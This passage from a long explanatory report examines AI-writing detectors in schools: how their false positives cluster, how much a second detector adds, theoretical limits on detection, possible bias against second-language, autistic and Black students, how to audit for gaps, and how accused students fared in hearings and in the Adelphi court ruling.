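The next table compares two universities where the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays on average. At the first, every honest student has a 1% chance of being flagged on each essay. At the second, 90% of honest students are never flagged, and the other 10% have a 10% chance on each essay.

| Wrong flags over 40 essays | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated in a tenth of students |
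|---|---|---|
| At least one | 33% of students | 9.9% of students |
| At least two | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| At least three | 0.7% | 7.8% |

When wrong flags are concentrated on certain students, fewer students are ever wrongly flagged, but those who are get about four wrong flags each. The average false positive rate is the same in both columns, so a school can't tell from a supplier's published figure which university it resembles.

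Each applicant submitted five admissions essays, which allows a rough test of whether errors cluster on the same writers. GPTZero labelled 1.4% of the 2020 essays "AI" or "mixed". If those errors were independent, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged; if they were concentrated in a tenth of applicants, 5.3% would have. The actual figure was 6.4%, which suggests only mild clustering. However, five essays for one application are far fewer than a student writes in four years of coursework, and a few writers who are flagged often would hardly change the total.

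Even a small group of such writers matters in schools that punish a second offence more heavily, because it makes an honest student more likely to be flagged twice. A teacher may accept that one flag could be a mistake, but not two. If errors are spread evenly, the chance that a detector wrongly flags two particular essays by the same student is 1 in 10,000. In the concentrated case, it is 1 in 1,000 across all honest students and 1 in 100 for those in the affected tenth.

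If false flags are spread evenly across students, an AI-written essay is 85 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (85% against 1%). If they are concentrated in a tenth of students, an AI-written essay by a student in that tenth is 8.5 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (85% against 10%). A second flag is therefore much weaker evidence against the students most likely to receive one. A school should not treat an earlier flag as an earlier offence, and before relying on a second flag, it could run the detector on work the student wrote under supervision. If the detector flags that work too, its flag on the disputed essay is weak evidence.

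### What a second detector adds

A teacher who doubts a flag may run the essay through another detector. A second flag adds less evidence if the two detectors make the same mistakes.

With 5% of essays AI-written and a false positive rate of 1%, the university's first detector produces 4,250 correct flags and 950 wrong ones. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates. If its errors are independent, it will also flag about 10 of the 950 honest essays and 3,610 of the 4,250 AI-written ones, so only 0.3% of the essays flagged by both will be honest. But if it was trained on similar data, it might repeat half of the first detector's wrong flags and 95% of its correct ones. Then about 4,500 essays would be flagged by both, and 475 of them, or 10.5%, would be honest, compared with 18% for the first detector alone.

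Early detectors often wrongly flagged the same essays. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 human-written English-test essays. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, compared with at most about three if their errors had been independent.

Agreement between detectors is weakest as evidence when they measure nearly the same thing. *Style as a Confound* tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT. Four that relied on the predictability of words each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts, while another flagged almost none. Someone could therefore have cited four matching results as evidence that a human-written manuscript was AI-written.

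Detectors that work in different ways can provide more independent evidence. Visokay and colleagues compared the free Pangram model, a trained classifier, with Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But the free Pangram model made more of its errors on long pages and Binoculars on short ones, so among pages of similar length, their errors could still overlap more than chance would predict.

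Two detectors from the same company were less independent, at least in what they missed. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the free Pangram model had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimates because including it would have counted the same evidence twice. A second "human" verdict from a related product is therefore weaker evidence in a student's favor than it seems. The two models did not share wrong flags, however. Pangram 4 cleared all 1,593 of the older web pages in its sample that the free model had flagged, which shows that a better detector can correct a worse one even when the same company makes both.

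### Why some wrong flags may be unavoidable

Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that better products can lower the false positive rate only so far, a limit that the calculations so far leave out. Students write in many different ways, and a detector given a single essay can't compare it with the author's usual writing. If some students' writing closely resembles AI text, any detector that catches most AI essays must also flag many of theirs.

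Garland measures the resemblance with total variation distance. Take two sources of text, P and Q, and any set A of possible texts. Each source has some probability of producing a text in that set. The distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any choice of set can give:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The maximum is over all sets A, and the sum is over all possible texts x. The distance is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

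As a small example, suppose a "text" is a single choice between "because" and "since". A student picks each word half the time, while an AI model picks "because" 60% of the time. The total variation distance between them is ½(|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1. A detector that flags "because" catches 60% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 50% of the student's. No rule can achieve a gap between these two rates of more than ten percentage points.

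The same limit applies to whole essays. The texts that a detector flags form one such set A, so its detection rate can exceed a student's personal false positive rate by at most the distance between that student's writing and AI text:

Student's false positive rate ≥ d − TV(student, AI)

Now suppose that a share s of students write within distance δ of AI text. Each of them has a false positive rate of at least d − δ, and nobody else's can be below zero. Averaging over all students gives Garland's first bound:

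Average false positive rate ≥ s × (d − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The average false positive rate is therefore at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submit one honest essay, the detector will wrongly flag at least 750 of them on average.

The second bound covers the worst case. Suppose that a school wants no student, however they write, to face a false positive rate above some limit α. Let δ* be the distance between AI text and the student who writes most like it. That student's rate is at least d − δ*, so keeping it below α requires:

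d ≤ α + δ*

If the false-positive limit is 1% for each student, and the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at distance 0.05 from it, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays. One student can therefore limit how many AI essays the detector catches across the whole university.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) had already used this distance to argue that detection must get harder as AI writing approaches human writing. That paper treated human writing as a single source, whereas Garland's bounds allow for a different source for each student. Detection would remain difficult even if AI models stopped improving, as long as some students wrote like existing models.

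The mathematics is sound, but the example depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Garland calls them illustrative and chose them to match the high error rates reported in earlier studies. A distance of 0.05 between whole essays is also extremely small. Given equal numbers of essays by such a student and by the AI model, even the best possible detector would identify only 52.5% correctly.

Such closeness is less likely in longer texts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that small differences add up as a detector sees more sentences. In the "because" example, 100 independent choices would raise the distance from 0.1 to nearly 0.7, and 400 would raise it above 0.95. Choices in a real essay are not independent, so the distance grows more slowly. Still, a student whose individual sentences look like a chatbot's may be easy to distinguish from one over 1,500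 words.

Garland's case that the example is realistic has two weak points. First, it relies partly on the 61.3% error rate from 2023, but errors by those detectors don't prove that the writing itself overlapped. A better detector might have separated the same texts. Second, Garland uses estimates that compared human writing as a whole with AI text to infer that some students may be within 0.1 of AI text. That doesn't follow, because an AI model that wrote like the average of all students would be at distance 0 from the student body as a whole, yet it could be far from every individual. Garland's appendix notes that the distance for the whole group can't exceed the average distance for individuals, so it may be much smaller.

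### Testing the bound against measured error rates

The first bound also works in reverse. A measured false positive rate limits how many students can write like AI:

s ≤ average false positive rate / (d − δ)

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detection rate of 95% and Garland's distance of 0.05, the limit is 0.001 / 0.90, or about 0.11%. That would be 11 students in 10,000, compared with 1,000 in Garland's example. Even at a distance of 0.5, which allows far more difference between the student and the AI model, the limit is only about 0.2%.

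If both rates hold for the same kind of essay, very few of the students who write it can overlap with AI as much as Garland imagines. But at a distance of 0.05, the detector would have to flag at least 90% of those students' honest essays. The average across the university could be 0.1% even if the detector flagged a handful of students nearly every time.

Showing that one student's false positive rate is below 1% would take about 300 honest essays without a flag, which is more than anyone writes in a degree. Schools therefore can't check a guarantee that limits the rate for the worst-affected student, whatever the supplier's average rate.

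The test also depends on the detection rate, which is less certain than the false positive rate and comes from different kinds of text. If a detector caught only 10% of the AI essays on some assignment, the same false positive rate of 0.1% would allow up to 2% of students to be within 0.05 of AI text. If it caught 5% or fewer, the bound would set no limit. So a low false positive rate alone doesn't show that students write differently from AI.

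Overlap also depends on the task. Garland expects more of it when everyone summarizes the same article in 500 words, because the assignment gives students and chatbots few choices. Personal reflection should produce less. The 0.1% figure comes from application essays, which are close to personal reflection, so short factual answers could overlap more with AI writing. Garland recommends measuring false positives separately for each type of assignment and each group of students, and derives a similar bound for groups.

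Students can also reduce the distance on purpose by having an AI model imitate their style. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes a test by Epoch AI in which each model received five real passages by an author before writing its own. Pangram still caught 90% of the imitations and flagged no human passages, so the imitations as a group must have been at a distance of roughly 0.9 from the authors' real writing.

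Better imitation would make the trade-off much worse. If a model could write within 0.05 of a particular student's style, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of that student's honest essays could catch at most 5.1% of the imitations. To catch 80%, it would have to flag at least 75% of the honest essays. Companies that sell detectors to schools would probably accept the misses to keep the false positive rate low. Better imitation would then mostly increase the number of undetected AI essays, with few extra flags for honest students.

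## Are some students more likely to be wrongly flagged?

In a 2023 test, seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers and about 5% of essays by American schoolchildren. People still quote that result, but newer tests of commercial detectors have found a much smaller gap or none. Second-language writers may still be flagged more often than their classmates if more of them polish their essays with AI. There is less evidence about other groups, such as autistic or Black students, and it often concerns accusations rather than detector errors.

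### The 2023 test

The 61% figure comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The Stanford University researchers took 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum and compared them with 88 essays by US eighth-graders. At least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

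Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to vocabulary. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and simpler sentences. This lowers perplexity, and many early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI writing.

Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. In the first experiment, the detectors flagged fewer essays after AI had edited them, so the flags must have depended on the wording and not on AI involvement.

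The study has clear limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The samples were small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already old. The two groups also differed in more than language, since one wrote for an English test and the other for a school writing assessment. GPTZero says it stopped using perplexity later that year, although a trained classifier could still learn to associate plain English with AI.

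People still cite the result as if it described current products. HEPI's blog post of August 2026 gives the 61% figure without a date and calls international students the group that detectors misread most. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* (2026) and Ansari's *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) also cite the study as evidence about detectors in general. The study shows that a detector can be badly biased, but a school can't use it to determine the error rate of its current product.

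### Later tests that found no gap

Turnitin responded to the study in October 2023. It reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley's *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026). Turnitin was analysing its own product, but the result suggests one reason to enforce the minimum.

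In a much larger study published in 2024, researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE, built their own detectors for ChatGPT-written GRE essays and compared the results for native and non-native speakers. They found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Jiang, one of the researchers, puts the detectors' accuracy close to 100%.

That result may not carry over to coursework. Hao explains that standardized tests make detection easier because they have fixed questions, a time limit and a large supply of genuine answers. Training a detector on many non-native speakers' answers to the same question can stop it from treating plain English as a sign of AI. A company whose detector has to handle every assignment at every school can't collect genuine answers to each one.

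The admissions study by Isley and colleagues, which provides the best evidence on current commercial detectors, found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who took the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. This finding appears in a footnote without separate rates for each group, so the size of the gap the study could have missed is worth estimating.

Over the six years, 1,580 applicants submitted language test scores. If they were spread evenly, about 790 of them applied before ChatGPT and wrote nearly 4,000 essays. A gap like the one in 2023 would have been obvious in a sample of that size, but a gap between 0.2% and 0.3% could easily have gone unnoticed. Applicants to a selective master's programme also tend to write fluent English, so the finding may not hold for first-year students who are still learning the language.

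### Later tests that still find a gap

Some recent studies do find that second-language writers fare worse. Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah (2026) tested Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts, including essays by students learning English and texts by professional writers. Originality.ai did worse on the students' essays, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The comparison also can't separate the effect of writing in a second language from the effect of being a student. Garland cites the study as showing higher false positive rates for English learners, which overstates a borderline result for one of the two detectors.

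*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) mentions a larger comparison by Stowe and colleagues, in which sixteen systems more often labelled English learners' essays as machine-written. The paper also criticizes research in this area for looking for unfairness mainly in writers' characteristics, such as language or dialect. Writing conditions can also affect the result, and they often differ between the groups researchers compare.

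Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) avoid part of this problem in *BAID* by comparing US school students who took the same kind of writing test. They ran four open-source detectors on about 4,000 essays by English learners and 4,000 by other students. The paper does not define its measures clearly, but on the most likely reading, one detector, Desklib, wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the others. The other three had gaps of two to six percentage points between the groups, and each wrongly flagged more than a third of the essays in both. Error rates this high make a detector unsuitable for schools, even if they are the same for both groups.

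*Style as a Confound* tests the vocabulary explanation more directly because it compares the same academic manuscripts, written by non-native authors, before and after native-speaking editors revised them. If non-native phrasing triggered the flags, this editing should have reduced them.

On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with one detector, MAGE, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with another, Fast-DetectGPT. Non-native style therefore doesn't shift every detector's results in the same direction. The study included no native authors for comparison and no commercial detectors, and one of its three authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

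Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, examined manuscripts by one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. Their simulated detectors flagged 62% of the manuscripts under one rule and 38% under another. The researchers don't claim that commercial products behave the same way, and because the author was chosen for having been flagged, the case can't show how often other writers are flagged. It is consistent with the earlier concern that the same few people may be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

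### How permitted editing can create a gap

Even if a detector's error rate on unaided writing is the same for every group, it can wrongly flag one group of students more often if that group makes more use of permitted AI editing. Suppose a school allows students to polish their essays with AI, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unaided essays and 40% of polished ones, whoever wrote them. If 10% of native speakers and 30% of second-language writers polish their essays, the detector will flag 4.1% of the native speakers' honest essays and 12.1% of the second-language writers'.

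These shares of students are invented, but the 40% is near the bottom of the range Karr and colleagues found for reworded abstracts. They warn that students who use AI to translate or clarify their own work could be flagged more often for this reason, although they did not test translation or a group of multilingual writers.

Some evidence suggests that AI use differs between groups. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero labelled at least one essay "AI" for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The programme banned AI, so these flags don't show how often students use permitted help. The difference could come from rule-breaking, permitted editing or detector error, and the detector's results alone can't separate them. A school therefore shouldn't measure detector bias by comparing flag rates on current essays.

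The effect of polishing an essay with AI appears to have reversed since 2023. Liang and colleagues pointed out that non-native writers might need AI tools to avoid being mistaken for AI, because richer vocabulary made early detectors less likely to flag their writing. With current commercial detectors, AI polishing is more likely to cause a flag than prevent one, so a student who follows the older advice could be flagged for an essay that would otherwise have passed.

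### Differences between academic fields

Flag rates also vary by subject. The table shows Karr and colleagues' results for abstracts from 2023–2025, both as published and after an AI model reworded them.

| Field | Originals flagged by Pangram | Originals flagged by GPTZero | Reworded versions flagged by Pangram | Reworded versions flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
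| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

Pangram flagged 27% of the theology originals and 2% of the chemistry ones, but these are not false positive rates, because some authors may have used AI. Neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–2015, which puts the error rate on the older abstracts below about 2% at 95% confidence. For most of the recent flags to be errors, that rate would need to have risen about tenfold, so AI use seems more likely to explain much of the difference.

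The results for reworded abstracts are harder to explain that way, since the same model followed the same instructions in every field. Pangram flagged 92% of them in theology and 70% in computer science. Across the recent abstracts and their AI rewrites, texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, while texts with more numbers and symbols tended to score lower. A theology student may therefore be more likely to be flagged than a computer science student after the same permitted edit. The study doesn't prove this, because some of the recent originals may already have contained AI text, and the correlations were modest, at around 0.3 for vocabulary.

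Hadra and colleagues found that Turnitin and Originality.ai were more accurate in the humanities than in science. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, because accuracy also depends on how many AI texts a detector misses. A detector that flags more texts in one field, both human and AI-written, could catch more AI-written texts there and still wrongly flag more honest students.

### Autistic and other neurodivergent students

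Some autistic writers suspect that their style leads to false accusations. Chambers and Kelley describe a student who blamed her "formulaic" writing, and a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and thought being autistic was the reason.

Chambers and Kelley tested the idea on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums with similar kinds of posts. They used only one post per person so that frequent writers could not dominate the result. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

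Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, and posts from the autism forums were shorter on average. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on about 33,000 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of posts from the general forums, a difference of about five per 1,000. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from what people discussed. The researchers also couldn't confirm who was autistic, and some autistic people surely posted in the general forums, which could have hidden part of a real gap.

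The posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, so the explanation proposed for second-language writers doesn't fit here. The RoBERTa detector used in the study is also a poor guide to current products, because its error rate varied widely between the earlier tests. The study doesn't give schools an error rate they can use, but it does give them a reason to test current detectors on autistic students' essays.

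Basu and colleagues grouped all disabled students together, without separating autism or dyslexia from other conditions. On the same reading of their figures, Desklib wrongly flagged 19% of disabled students' essays and 16% of others. Another detector wrongly flagged 81% and 63%, while a third flagged disabled students less often (74% against 85%). These results don't consistently show which students are at greater risk.

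### Black students and unequal suspicion

In a 2023 US survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. The survey measured students' reports of accusations, which teachers can make without using a detector. Muhlbauer nonetheless repeats the comparison with white teenagers as evidence against detectors.

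The limited evidence on detector errors by race is mixed. The figures from Basu and colleagues probably mean that all four open-source detectors flagged Black students' test essays slightly less often than white students' (13% versus 14% for Desklib). But all four flagged short messages in African American English more often than messages in standard American English, although for one the gap was only a percentage point. These messages are much too short for reliable detection, but the results suggest that dialect could matter in informal assignments.

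If detectors make similar errors on both groups' essays, the survey gap may come from what teachers do. They might check some students' work more often, or believe some students' explanations more readily. Black students might also attend schools that use detectors more often. The survey doesn't show which of these explains the gap, but a school can check its own records to compare how often staff act on similar scores for different groups.

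Suspicion can also begin with a teacher's impression of a student's English. Muhlbauer describes an instructor who thought a paper was too polished because it did not match the student's spoken English. The student, who had revised the paper with Grammarly, denied using AI to write it and offered to show version histories. The instructor eventually cleared the paper but warned the student about Grammarly and the thesaurus. A more accurate detector would not have prevented the suspicion, because it came from an assumption about how well the student could write.

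Similar assumptions could affect autistic students. Chambers and Kelley note that one admissions officer's criteria for spotting AI writing closely resembled descriptions of autistic people's narrative style. If a school stops using detectors and lets staff rely on such criteria, it may no longer be able to measure how often it wrongly flags students.

### Garland's bound for groups

Garland extends the earlier argument about overlap to groups of students. Imagine picking a student at random from a group and taking one of their essays. If essays chosen this way are hard to distinguish from AI text, any detector that catches most AI essays must also wrongly flag many of the group's own:

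Group's average false positive rate ≥ d − TV(group, AI)

As before, d is the detection rate and TV is the total variation distance. If a detector catches 85% of AI essays and the distance is 0.80, it must wrongly flag at least 5% of the group's essays. If the distance is 0.95, the bound is below zero, so it sets no minimum.

Like the earlier bound, this one works in reverse. If a detector catches 95% of AI essays on an assignment and wrongly flags 0.5% of a group's essays, the distance for that group must be at least 0.945.

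A school can't easily use the bound to predict errors, because it would have to show that the distance between the group's essays and AI essays is small. If a classifier sorts equal numbers of the two with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, or 0.8 for an accuracy of 90%. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better classifier might tell them apart. Garland therefore recommends measuring each group's false positive rate directly.

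### How to check for a gap

In Garland's audit, the school takes essays it knows people wrote, such as those from before ChatGPT, and groups them by the student's first language, degree programme and year of study, and by type of assignment. It runs the detector on each group and compares the false positive rates. It also tests the detector on AI essays for the same assignments, because a detector that flags nothing would have a false positive rate of zero for every group.

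The main practical difficulty is sample size. If the true false positive rates of two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of essays needed from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 0.5% and 2%, the formula gives about 860 essays per group. The next table shows how quickly this number grows as the gap shrinks.

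| False positive rates in the two groups | Essays needed per group | Expected wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 3 and 14 |
| 0.5% and 2% | 860 | 4 and 17 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 23 and 47 |
| 0.1% and 0.4% | 4,300 | 4 and 17 |

These figures are slightly too low when the expected number of flags is small. A common correction raises the 860 to about 990. The earlier audit of 300 human-written essays was too small to settle the question, because splitting them into two groups of 150 would leave only about one wrong flag in one group and three in the other.

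The school should use one essay per student to keep the results independent. If a fifth of the example university's 10,000 students write in a second language, one year's archive would provide 2,000 of their essays. That is enough to detect the gap between 0.5% and 2%, but detecting the gaps in the last two rows would require several years of essays or a joint audit with other universities. Scanning 1,720 essays with Pangram would cost about $120 at the tripled rate used earlier, so the hard part is finding the essays and recording each writer's group.

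Comparing many groups increases the risk of finding a difference that does not exist. Five groups give ten pairs, and ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such false result. The school should decide in advance which comparisons matter most and repeat the test on new essays if it finds a difference.

Garland also recommends setting separate thresholds for each group and type of assignment. Different thresholds for lab reports and reflective essays are easy to justify, but setting them by first language is much harder to defend. The same essay could be flagged or cleared depending on who submitted it, and the practice could conflict with discrimination law. If the audit finds a large gap between language groups on one type of assignment, it would be simpler to switch the detector off for everyone on assignments of that type.

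An audit of unaided essays will still miss any gap in wrongful flags that permitted editing creates. To measure that gap, the school could edit a sample of the same essays with the tools it allows, run the edited versions through the detector, and survey students anonymously about how often they use such tools.

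## What happens to a student who is accused?

A flag usually goes first to the teacher, who decides whether to drop it, settle it with the student or report it. If the teacher reports it, an official or a panel investigates, decides whether misconduct probably took place and, if so, sets a penalty, which the student can usually appeal. Anyone in this process can catch a detector's mistake by looking at other evidence, but the mistake goes uncorrected if each person assumes that someone else has already looked. Courts and complaints bodies rarely decide whether the student used AI, and most students who have overturned a finding did so because the school's procedure was unfair.

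### From flag to accusation

Teachers are often best placed to catch a mistake, because they know the student and can ask. John Grady, the Ohio teacher mentioned earlier, told NPR that he checks an essay's revision history when GPTZero scores it above 50%. If the history shows few edits and little time spent writing, he tells the student about the flag and asks for an explanation, so an honest student can respond before anyone makes a formal accusation. He estimates that about three-quarters of those who used AI admit it, and they then rewrite the essay for less credit.

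In a Maryland case that NPR reported in December 2025, a teacher penalized a 17-year-old student before discussing the accusation with her. In September, the teacher sent her a screenshot of a detector giving a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on a piece that included a description of the music she listens to. She replied through the school's online platform that she hadn't, and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher did not answer and lowered her grade. When the student's mother met the teacher in mid-November, the teacher said that they had never seen her daughter's message. The mother said that after the meeting, the teacher no longer believed the student had used AI.

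The score suggested a human writer, and the district advised its staff not to rely on detectors, but neither fact helped the student for about two months. NPR describes no hearing or formal finding, so the grade was the only decision she could appeal.

### What a school has to prove

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints against universities in England and Wales. Its *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct puts the burden of proof on the university, so the student does not have to disprove the charge. The university decides on the balance of probability, meaning misconduct must be more likely than not. Adelphi University in New York and the University of Minnesota, whose cases are described below, use the same standard under the name "preponderance of the evidence". This standard is much easier to meet than the criminal standard, beyond reasonable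 doubt.

A flag alone could in theory meet this standard, but it is weaker evidence against students who deny using AI. In the earlier example of a university where AI wrote 5% of essays and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, 82% of the flags were correct. But students who admit using AI don't need a contested hearing. If three-quarters of the correctly flagged students admit it, as Grady estimates, about 1,060 of the 4,250 correct flags remain in dispute, along with all 950 wrong ones. Only 53% of the disputed flags are correct. A panel that upheld them all would barely meet the standard on average, and it would make 950 wrong findings.

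Grady's figure is rough, and it comes from a class where admitting AI use carries little penalty. If the penalty were expulsion, fewer students would admit it, and a denial would be weaker evidence of innocence.

A student who didn't use AI can't easily prove it, because not using a chatbot leaves no record. An empty search history covers only one device or account. Drafts and version histories are better evidence, but a suspicious teacher may not accept them. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who had shown someone the version history of their work without being believed, and who asked, "How can I prove my innocence?" A low score from a second detector isn't proof either, since detectors miss a good deal of disguised AI text.

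Evidence that a student used AI can be much more conclusive than evidence that they did not, for example when an essay cites books that do not exist. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the school. In practice, the burden moves to the student once a panel treats a detector's flag as proof and asks the student to answer it.

### Where hearings go wrong

The OIA expects a university to tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so. The university should share all its evidence, including the detector's report, in time for the student to respond, and give reasons for both the decision and the penalty. With this guidance, the OIA published five case summaries, *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Three of the students won in full or in part, one settled and one lost. The summaries show how panels can miss mistakes, but five selected cases can't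 show how often students win.

In one case, a panel found against an autistic student after comparing the essay with some of the student's other work. The student had described their planning and notes, and pointed out that the software had previously flagged another of their essays, which the university accepted as genuine. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the panel had not properly considered this evidence and had relied on material the student never saw. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. Comparing an essay with earlier work can provide good evidence, but only if the student has a chance to explain the differences.

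Universities often test a suspicion with a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. In another case, an international student did poorly in a viva and received a mark of zero. The student said they could not remember the work well because so much time had passed since submission. Poor recall long after a deadline can result from ordinary forgetting as well as from AI use. The OIA upheld this complaint too. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva, and the examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had written the assignment.

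A third panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. According to the transcript, the student, who wasn't a native English speaker, had mentioned only looking up synonyms on Google. The penalties included a 10% reduction in the student's overall degree mark. The OIA partly upheld the complaint, although it accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person. It also criticized the university for not considering the student's drafts, even though its own procedures required it to, and for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

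In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) says that a substantial body of research shows this unreliability. The newer tests of commercial detectors have had more mixed results, and the OIA faulted the university only for ignoring the question.

In the case that settled, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay, and the university believed AI had invented some of the references. The student said they had recorded the references wrongly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university upheld the charge without explaining why it found this evidence unconvincing. The university offered to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns.

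The student who lost had not declared AI use on the submission form, but told examiners in a viva that AI had helped write the dissertation. The OIA was satisfied that the university had considered the student's notes and explanations and had made its rules clear. The student complained of getting no credit for being honest. If a university gives no such credit, fewer students may admit AI use, leaving panels with more disputed cases, which they are worst at deciding.

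### The Adelphi University case

The best-known ruling against a university concerns Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University on Long Island. The details come from the judgment, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), and from the local newspaper, Newsday.

Newby was in Bridges, Adelphi's $5,000-a-semester support programme for students with autism and related conditions. In November 2024, he submitted a history essay on Christianity and Islam he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. The professor gave it zero. Turnitin had scored it as 100% AI-generated, and the professor wrote that it lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student". A tutor's help is one innocent reason an essay might not sound like its author.

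On 20 November, the professor met Newby and asked whether he had used Grammarly, which can generate text as well as correct it. The professor reported that Newby said he had, but Newby maintains he said that a tutor, not Grammarly, had helped with his grammar. The professor filed a misconduct report the same day.

Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and one made by Grammarly, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. On 3 December, the university's academic integrity officer told him that the professor "has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. He suggested that Newby reply that he disagreed and had not used AI for the essay.

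The professor thought the office would decide, but the office wrote its notice as if the professor already had. Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining that he had not had a fair hearing or an adviser. Two days later, the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that the evidence met their standards.

The workshop was a light penalty, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby sued in July 2025, and his mother told Newsday the family had spent six figures on legal costs. In its defence, Adelphi called Turnitin reliable and said the professor had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of grading experience.

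### What the court decided

On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and the rejection of the appeal, and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The judge found both decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason", mainly because the professor's email undermined the charge on which they rested. The judgment also identifies three failures of procedure:

- Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but the judge disagreed.
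- The code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on a preponderance of the relevant information. The officer had not even considered the two contrary detector results.
- The officer who issued the original decision also handled the appeal, which deprived Newby of the meaningful appeal that the university's rules promised.

Marber made no finding about who wrote the essay and did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate. When New York courts review discipline at a private university, they ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Some reports went further than the ruling, including CBS News's *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, which said the court had found that Newby did not use AI. *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026), by the law firm LCW, is more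 accurate and attributes the result to a lack of fair process.

Few accused students will have an email like Newby's, and its meaning is debatable. The professor was surprised by the procedure but did not plainly say he had changed his mind about the essay. The three procedural points matter more widely, because many universities promise students advisers, hearings and appeals.

The officer had to consider the contrary detector results but did not have to accept them. A panel could reasonably give a 0% score little weight, as long as it explained why.

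### Cases that institutions won

In December 2023, Turnitin flagged parts of a documentary script by two students at Hingham High School in Massachusetts. Their teacher checked the revision history and found large pasted passages. One of the students had spent only about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. The script also cited books that do not exist, including one by "Jane Doe". According to the school, that student admitted copying text from Grammarly and described the prompt he had used. He received zeros on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, and had to start again on a new topic.

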